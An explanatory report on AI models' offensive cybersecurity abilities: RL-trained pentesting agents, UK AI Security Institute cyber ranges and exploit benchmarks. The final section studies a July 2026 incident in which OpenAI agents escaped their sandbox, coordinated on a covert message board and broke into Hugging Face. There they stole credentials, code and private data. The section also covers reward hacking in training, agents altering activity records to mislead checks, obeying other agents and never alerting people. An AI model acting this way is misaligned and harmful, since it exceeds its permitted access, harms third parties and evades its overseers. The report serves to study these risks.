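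Supervised training can also work well without RL. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports gains of up to 9.9 points on three CTF benchmarks after training on just 486 successful attempts. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a 32-billion-parameter model that reached 72.7% on AutoPenBench after training on 1,000 expert accounts, three times Pentest-R1's score. The two models differ in size, and their studies may have counted completed tasks differently. Still, the result suggests that expert accounts are probably of some use for imitation, although the comparison by Kong and colleagues might suggest otherwise.

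### What carried over to new tasks

Normann and colleagues generated their training machines from ten families of weakness and left out the passwords, file locations and programs used in the test. The trained model succeeded in all 100 runs on the ten test tasks from those families, so it had done more than memorize answers.

The model did much worse on a family of tasks that the team had withheld from training, which involved escaping from a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine. It succeeded in only two of ten runs, and all eight of its failures were on this one task. In each failed run, it noticed the relevant access but could not complete the escape.

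The cryptography model was tested on two other benchmarks, with uneven results. On picoCTF, a set of 120 mixed challenges, two versions trained with hints solved 18% of the challenges at least once in eight attempts, up from 7% or 10% (the paper gives both figures). The version trained without hints, which had been the most consistent on cryptography, gained one percentage point.

The second benchmark was a multiple-choice quiz on cryptography. One version's score rose from about 4% to 19%, and the other two hardly changed. The questions had between four and eight options. If only one option is correct, random guessing among eight would produce at least one right answer in eight attempts about 66% of the time. All the models scored far below this, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. The improvement may come mostly from giving usable answers more often, though Muzsai and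 colleagues treat it as a sign of transferable problem-solving.

*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives clearer evidence of transfer, though for a narrower skill. It trained a model to find vulnerabilities in source code and tested it on software projects collected separately from the training data. The model's score on a strict measure, which can't be improved by calling most code vulnerable, rose from 0.093 to 0.248 after supervised training and to 0.302 after RL.

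Xiaomi's small model had an easier test, because its test tasks came from the same distribution as its training tasks.

### New ability or better use of old ability

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* argues that checkable rewards let agents discover attack strategies not found in human examples. Yue and colleagues were much less optimistic about RL for language models in general, based on tests in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

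Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while slightly reducing the range of problems they could solve. By contrast, they found that training a model to imitate a stronger one could add new ways of reasoning.

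The group calculation may explain this, because a problem that the model never solves gives it no success to learn from. RL therefore strengthens what already works at least occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of standard RL but argues that a curriculum, which usually moves from easier tasks to harder ones, can take a model beyond its original limits. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer interaction with an environment might also produce new abilities, and security agents do interact with one.

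The security studies can't settle whether RL adds new ability or brings out existing ability, because they allow only three to ten attempts per task. A base model that fails ten times might still succeed within a few hundred attempts. But the details of the studies mostly fit the view that RL brings out existing ability. Before training, the cryptography model often wrote working code and then made up an answer instead of running it. Much of its early improvement came from running code successfully and giving answers in the required form, although its rate of correct solutions kept rising after those gains levelled off. On AutoPenBench, Pentest-R1 completed eight times as many tasks as its base model, but the share of intermediate steps completed rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%. This suggests that the base model could already do many of the steps and that RL helped it combine them.

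The results on the withheld container task support the same conclusion. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the team's security training, succeeded in all ten runs. Normann and colleagues think their model failed because it had learned too little about containers in pretraining, and that RL tends to amplify what a model has already learned.

RL can make a model more dangerous without giving it a new ability in Yue and colleagues' sense. A model that succeeds at a break-in once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256, so by their measure it probably already has the ability. But an intruder on a defended network is unlikely to get 256 attempts, so raising the success rate from 1% to 90% would make the model far more useful to a spy.

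### Security tasks or general training

It is also unclear how much of a model's hacking skill comes from security training. In the RL run for Xiaomi's large models, security tasks made up 4% of the mix and coding tasks 68%. The larger of the two models scored 17.8% on ExploitGym, a test of turning bugs into working attacks, compared with 0.2% for its predecessor. But the two generations differ in other ways, and Xiaomi reports no version trained without the security tasks, so those tasks may have been essential to the improvement or nearly irrelevant.

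Normann and colleagues' comparison shows that models can become good at the same task with or without specialised training. Without it, Qwen3 14B, a larger model from the same family as the 4-billion-parameter one they trained, succeeded in 51.7% of runs, Gemma 4 31B in 80.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 100%. Training still raised the small model's success rate above Gemma's, for an estimated $121 in computing costs. When runs were limited to five rounds instead of 20, the small model succeeded in 78.3% of them, compared with 66.7% for Claude.

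A model trained without security tasks might therefore still be able to hack. To measure how much difference those tasks make, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on coding and another on security, then test both on unfamiliar security tasks. Xiaomi trained separate copies of its small model on coding and security, but it reports the bug-triggering score only for the copy trained on security.

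## Tests of current models on realistic networks

The training studies above used small models and mostly short tasks on a single machine. Testers have also asked much larger models to carry out a whole intrusion, starting from a foothold in a network and ending with taking control of it or stealing its data. In April 2026, one model completed such an attack on a weakly defended practice network in three of ten attempts. By November, two newer models had broken into a much better secured network in every run that finished. Neither network had people defending it.

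### How a range test works

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, runs several cyber ranges. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, while the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an attack that ends in full control of the network. Either way, the agent must move through several machines running real software.

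The tester gives the agent standard attack tools, an explicit instruction to attack and access to the network, so the test skips the stage where a real intruder has to get in. The model works the same way as the ReAct agent that played NetSecGame.

The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The designers can number the steps because they planted a vulnerable route for the agent to find. Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, which limits how much text the model can process and write. When the record of an attack grows too long for the model, the surrounding software condenses it. The testers repeat the attack, often ten times, because a model's output varies between runs.

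Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and finished the 32-step attack in three of them. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps. The overall average doesn't show how often the model finished the attack, because ten attempts that all stopped at step 22 would have produced the same figure.

The chance of finishing also depends heavily on how reliably the model completes each step. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently with the same probability p, the chance of finishing would be p³². A 96.3% success rate per step would give a 30% chance of finishing, and 98.4% would give 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a modest improvement on each can still turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does.

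### What models could do in 2025, with and without help

A year or so earlier, leading models could seldom complete an attack across several machines. For *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The goal was to exfiltrate important data files in ten of them and to gain full administrator rights on important machines in the other 30. All the weaknesses were already public, and nobody defended the networks.

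Singer and colleagues gave each agent five 75-minute attempts per network and counted a network as a success if the agent obtained at least one target, such as a file, in any attempt. The best existing agent they found used Claude Sonnet 4 and a prompt written with an expert's help. It succeeded in three of the 40 networks. In one of these, modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, it stole data from one of many database servers.

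The agent's logs showed two main problems. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of what it tried was irrelevant to the attack, and it got the commands wrong in 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks. It also had trouble keeping to a plan as its record filled up with output. One command returned more than 30,000 characters, mostly file locations.

Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, which separates planning from execution. The model chooses among five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain more privileges, look for information, and exfiltrate data. Conventional software turns each task into commands. If the model asks for data to leave the network, for example, the software works out a route and makes the transfer. Two other components keep track of what the agent has discovered and suggest possible routes to a target. The results in the 40 networks were:

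| Number of networks in which the agent | Sonnet 4 alone | Sonnet 4 with Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained at least one target | 3 | 37 |
| Did so in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Obtained at least half of the targets | 0 | 21 |
| Obtained all of them | 0 | 9 |

The five tasks closely resemble the five types of action in NetSecGame, so Incalmo turns a realistic network back into something like a simulator, with prepared actions that mostly work. This seems to be the main reason for its success. When the team replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file, all ten models failed in all ten networks used for this comparison. Removing the model's access to the other two components did less harm, reducing the number of networks where it succeeded by between one and five. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all five tasks itself, it failed in all three networks tested.

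With this help, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, stole all the data from every database in the Equifax-like network (the paper gives the number of databases as both 25 and 48). Sonnet 4 had taken one file without the help. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15.

Newer models seem to need such a layer much less, since Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones without one. But the software around a model still affects its results. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that adding inexpensive software changed the ranking of models in attack tests by the consultancy Booz Allen. A test score therefore measures the model and its software together, and an attacker may have better software than the tester.

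### From The Last Ones to harder ranges

Before Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on The Last Ones, completing an average of 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three successes. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished the attack in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

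The institute has since built harder ranges. The completed attacks on four of its ranges were as follows, with dashes for combinations outside these comparisons:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Doing Life | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | none | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | none | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
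| Claude Mythos 5 | – | – | 2 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that have similar success rates. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be due to chance, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models.

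Doing Life is a small company network with basic protections. These include real-time antivirus software on every machine and the removal of weaker login methods, according to Faisal (2026) in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Kimi succeeded once on a harder version of this range and Mythos 5 came close, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

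The availability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matters more than its score, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Testers switched off the safeguards of Mythos 5 (the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with hacking), but did not need to do this with Kimi, which refused none of the tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones in offensive security. If this lag holds, safeguards on closed models delay wide access to a given level of skill by less than a year.

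### Zero Energy

The hardest range, Zero Energy, represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, a natural target for espionage. It took five months to design, build and secure. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. The models had to find weaknesses the designers had left unintentionally.

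Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The run in the headline was the fastest, taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and costing about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still far above any rate seen on the easier ranges.

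Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its ranges. In 2025, wrong commands had been one of the main reasons for failure, and Incalmo could exploit only weaknesses that its prepared software already covered.

A setup mistake made the range easier than the institute had planned by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start. They had no passwords, but their position was much like that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore strong evidence about moving through a secured network but weaker evidence about breaking in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version.

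The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that the smaller network could help an attacker by leaving less to search, or hinder one by offering fewer ways in. Internet access was off throughout. The value of this precaution is clear from the July 2026 tests. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that two models attacked real people and organisations during those tests.

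The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model meets OpenAI's definition of this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

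Another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found large gains but less consistent success. The average success rate on complete attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, so a perfect record on one network doesn't mean that the model can get through every network.

The public versions of these models are harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An intruder can try again after a refusal, but OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so repeated attempts risk triggering those limits.

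### Breaking one program

Some widely quoted scores come from tests that involve no company network. In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent receives the source code of a program and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Xiaomi trained its models on the same kind of task. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws from real software. In a further test, agents searched 431 projects without a specific target and found 25 flaws that nobody had reported. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor, covers 920 flaws and follows each from discovery to repair, so it tests defensive skill as much as offensive skill.

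A high position on CyberGym's leaderboard may be weak evidence of any single model's ability. TrendAI, a security company that competes there, says that the top entries combine three to seven models in different roles, and that it produced nearly a third of its own solutions with conventional methods that use no AI.

Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can go further and turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must make the program run unauthorised code. To prove success, it must recover a secret it could not otherwise access. A second AI agent then checks that the attempt used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

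ExploitGym has 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%) with a two-hour limit per task and the usual protections against exploits switched off. Success rates fell substantially with the protections on, but not to zero. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for the whole set, which is about $259 per working attack when failures are included.

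noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 42.4%, which would be about 380 tasks if it attempted the full set. The same page illustrates how quickly old flaws lose their value as a test. On ExploitBench, a separate benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but it scored only 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months.

An ExploitGym task involves much less than an espionage operation. The agent already knows which program to attack and where the flaw is. It can reset the target if something goes wrong, and its work ends as soon as it recovers the secret. A spy would still have to find valuable documents and get them out, and may not need the skill ExploitGym tests. The Equifax attackers got in through a flaw that had been public for two months, then found passwords stored in plain text and used them to reach the databases. A low ExploitGym score therefore does not prove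 that a model cannot steal data, although the benchmark's unsolved tasks played a part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Softer than a defended network

The main objection to the range results is that no range had people trying to stop the attack. The conditions were:

| Test | Defence | Response to alerts | Model safeguards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 networks used for Incalmo | None | None | On, at least for OpenAI's models | Up to $15 per attempt |
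| The Last Ones | None | None | Not stated for Mythos Preview | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Doing Life | Antivirus and other automated controls | No human response | Off for Mythos 5; Kimi as released | About $42 per successful Kimi attack |
| Zero Energy | Automated controls | No human response | Off | Median of $168 or $429 per success |
| ExploitGym | Protections built into the software, on or off | None | Off | Average of $34.55 per task for GPT-5.5 |

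CyberGym, like ExploitGym, has no defenders because it tests attacks on single programs. Its original evaluation cost more than $40,000 in model usage.

Singer and colleagues could not test GPT-5 or OpenAI's other reasoning models on the networks used for Incalmo because safeguards on the company's public service blocked the attacks.

The objection applied most strongly to The Last Ones, where the designers had planted a route and nothing discouraged the agent from setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The objection applies only partly to Zero Energy, which had no planted route and followed many standard security practices.

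Tests with planted flaws can overstate a model's ability. In Booz Allen's tests, models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. That was only one flaw, however, and in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, which involve unknown flaws in real software and hardware, but none of the "elite" ones.

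Real networks can also be easier to attack than a range that experts have just secured. Staff at the AI Security Institute used leading models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of their own research platform, and they found and fixed several problems that nobody had planted for a test.

Zero Energy does not show what effect a human response would have. On the Swedish range, human defenders limited the damage from an exploring attack but not from a direct one, which suggests that speed matters, although the attacker there was only a script. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would give a security team most of a day to react, provided the team noticed the attack. The models had no reason to avoid detection, so their behaviour on the range is also a poor guide to how well they could avoid it.

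### Limits on time and tokens

The opposite objection is that testers stop too early and so underestimate the models. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress near the 100-million-token limit, and the institute expects it would have gone further with more tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* similarly reports that, on the institute's shorter tasks, success rates without a token cap would be so high that researchers could no longer reliably estimate how long a task the models can handle.

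Time limits probably had the same effect in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview averaged 102 of the 120 minutes allowed per task, so it must have run out of time on many. But a larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops early. Claude Opus 4.7 used only 14 minutes on average and solved seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, which used 67 minutes and solved 15. Some of the models that Singer and colleagues tested also stopped after obtaining one target when there were more to find.

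The budget objection is convincing when a model fails, so failures in these tests are weak evidence that a model can't do something. A few hundred dollars is trivial for an intelligence agency, and the institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

On a defended network, though, money can't always buy another attempt. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 20% of attempts and that defenders notice half of the failures and shut it out for good. Even with an unlimited budget, its chance of ever succeeding is

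0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33.

Without defenders, the same agent would almost certainly succeed eventually. How much a larger budget helps a spy therefore depends on how often defenders notice failures, which none of these network tests measured.

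## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was using ExploitGym at the time to measure how well its models could attack software. Unlike the practice networks, Hugging Face is a working company with customers, private data and a security team.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the events, their likely causes and its response. For the other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

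### Warning signs from May to early July

The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software packages from an internal server that was connected to the internet. Many agents shared this server.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent could not open the files, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning about the problem for a long time, it tried to reach the internet through the package server. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the server asking others to upload it. More agents found these notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could leave notes without hacking anything.

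On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the server. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know about the message board or how significant the communication was.

By late June, the problem had spread from training to testing. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it. Staff then discovered that agents had taken control of the server, so they shut it down and built a new one, which also erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed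 on 7 July.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. The signals also show that agents had been using the same server to get around the same restrictions for about two months, so the July break-in was not a sudden change in behaviour.

### The break-in

When testing resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Most of those that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

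The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and use it as an outside base |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online and shares them |
| 11 July | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal internal credentials, and about 12 hours later another runs its own commands there |
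| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers and copy private files |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code, and Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

The main message board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a separate analysis of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

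Some agents looked for flaws, others searched for credentials, and a few handed out assignments. Some overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait. It still took them less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that an AI analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect something outside the agents' control ended the runs. The attack therefore lost its main coordinators at least a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. This makes it hard to judge how well the defenders would have coped with the full group.

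### What the agents took

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets on Hugging Face's live service, and gained full control of at least one of the underlying servers. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases, private network, messaging platform and code repositories.

They also downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They copied two sets of files from private areas of the site, a 16-megabyte archive and a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Both belonged to CyberGym, a benchmark whose tasks partly overlap with ExploitGym's. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one, so at least some private data became visible to outsiders.

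The agents seem to have done little damage beyond this. One proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, although the company was still checking whether the break-in had affected customers' data.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests, and they picked benchmark files out of a large company's systems. Nobody had told them where to look or marked a file as valuable, as the designers of a simulator do, so they had to use judgement that none of the simulated thefts required. The task was still easier than most espionage, because the agents knew the names of the benchmarks and could search for them.

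The incident provides less evidence about agents' ability to stay unnoticed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, so the agents left a long trail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. Agents with a reason to stay hidden might have behaved quite differently. But these agents did not need to stay hidden for long, since they had copied the files within about two days of first getting in.

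### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but did not know which model was responsible. It had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI tools. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its own role because agents had also been attacking its research systems. On 19 July, unusual activity linked to the package server set off an alert. A few hours later, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's servers. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of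 OpenAI's package server.

There is little doubt that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, because these details come from the records of two companies. The later accounts are less independent of each other. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page review of the incident.

### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of training and testing records for similar behaviour, using AI monitors that read the models' written reasoning. It found several cases in which training had rewarded agents for breaking out of a task's limits.

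In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. Instead, it got access to the hidden copy, took its code and submitted it as its own work. OpenAI quotes its reasoning: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

The copied answer earned a high reward, so training reinforced the copying. This was already a small data theft, since the agent took a file it was not supposed to have in order to earn the reward.

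Another agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward. It stole nothing, but it learned that taking control of a machine could complete a task that seemed impossible.

OpenAI reports that agents probed their surroundings beyond the limits of their task more and more often during part of one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this developed from exercises in which agents had an official tool for working together and did better when they used it.

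Most cheating in training was much milder and usually involved finding an answer on a public website or in a program's version history. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the loopholes it has observed. But at this scale of training, even a small share of missed cases can give a model many chances to learn from them.

### The tasks no model had solved

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever found the correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

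(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

One likely reason is that an agent that cannot solve its task has more incentive to look for another way to pass. Another is that agents probably spent longer on unsolved tasks, which gave them more chances to come across the board. The figure of 47 combines both effects.

OpenAI also gave agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do, and those with higher limits were more likely to join the message board. This evidence is closer to an experiment, because OpenAI chose the limits. But it doesn't show that an agent becomes more reckless as it goes on. An agent whose behaviour never changes might have a 0.1% chance of finding the board at each step. It would then have about a 10% chance of finding it within 100 steps and a 63% chance within 1,000.

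In practice, behaviour probably did change. OpenAI found that agents often went further outside the rules as they kept failing. The research model rarely gave up, which is useful when a task has a solution but can be dangerous when it has none.

How many of the tasks were truly impossible is also unclear. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model had solved. A possible explanation is that OpenAI's version of the test checked only the final answer, so models could have passed some impossible tasks by exploiting a different flaw or by cheating.

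### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get solutions to the test.

Wijk and colleagues found that most agents had little need for an answer key by the time of the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected to fail its check that they had used the intended flaw. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked, such as records of earlier test runs.

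The investigators had an AI model analyse 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Each agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
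| Restarting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two reasons. When limited to one main reason per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. These categories are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt could reveal an answer, how the scorer worked, or both. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

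By late August, the two accounts agreed more closely. OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a primary cause, but added that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they expected the scorer to check.

Both motives are forms of reward hacking, but the difference matters for prevention. If agents break in only to get answers, developers can reduce the risk by keeping answers off the internet. That would not have been enough here if most of the agents were looking for information about the scorer.

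The attack also did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Some agents altered parts of their own activity records while testing ways to mislead a check that did not exist. The theft therefore resulted from a mistaken idea of what would be rewarded.

### Whether the agents misunderstood the task

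Neither vague instructions nor a belief among the agents that Hugging Face was part of the exercise is a good alternative to reward hacking as an explanation for the attack. Each agent was told to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model check between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood they were acting outside their task. The agents often wrote that they were, and the investigators found none that had concluded otherwise. One agent reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

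A few agents held back. One saw that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another rejected a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. But such objections rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

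Messages from other agents seem to have made this worse. When one agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. Agents sometimes deferred to the message board as if it could authorize an attack. This may be partly because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, but the investigators' agreement with the company did not cover training.

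### Did training cause the break-in?

OpenAI says that rewarding complex cheating in training "may have contributed" to the research model's behaviour in July. It names three other factors: persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

There is good circumstantial evidence that training played a part. The research model was trained during the same weeks that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July, it used a rebuilt version of that server for the same purposes. Training had also rewarded agents for taking hidden answers and for gaining control of machines when a task offered no proper solution.

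But OpenAI has not published a comparison run, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from those rewards. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same model, one on the flawed tasks and the other either on repaired versions or with the reward set to zero for confirmed cheating, as Xiaomi did. They would then give both copies the same unsolved tasks in a secure sandbox. If only the first copy tried to break out, the rewards would be the likely cause.

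Without this test, the increase in probing during training could have other explanations. For example, OpenAI was also training the model to be more persistent, and a model that works longer on each task will probably try more things outside its limits, even if doing so has never earned it a reward.

OpenAI also chose which evidence to publish. After the incident, it improved its monitors to catch this type of behaviour, which helps to find cases but also makes it easier to see a pattern that fits the incident. The published trend covers part of one training run, and OpenAI gives no comparable trend for a model that did not go on to attack anyone.

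The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the problem was not unique to the research model. Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, which would mean it joined at a lower rate than the research model only if it ran more than 5% of all the agents OpenAI launched. The published reports don't include the number of agents launched on each model.

### What the outside investigators could check

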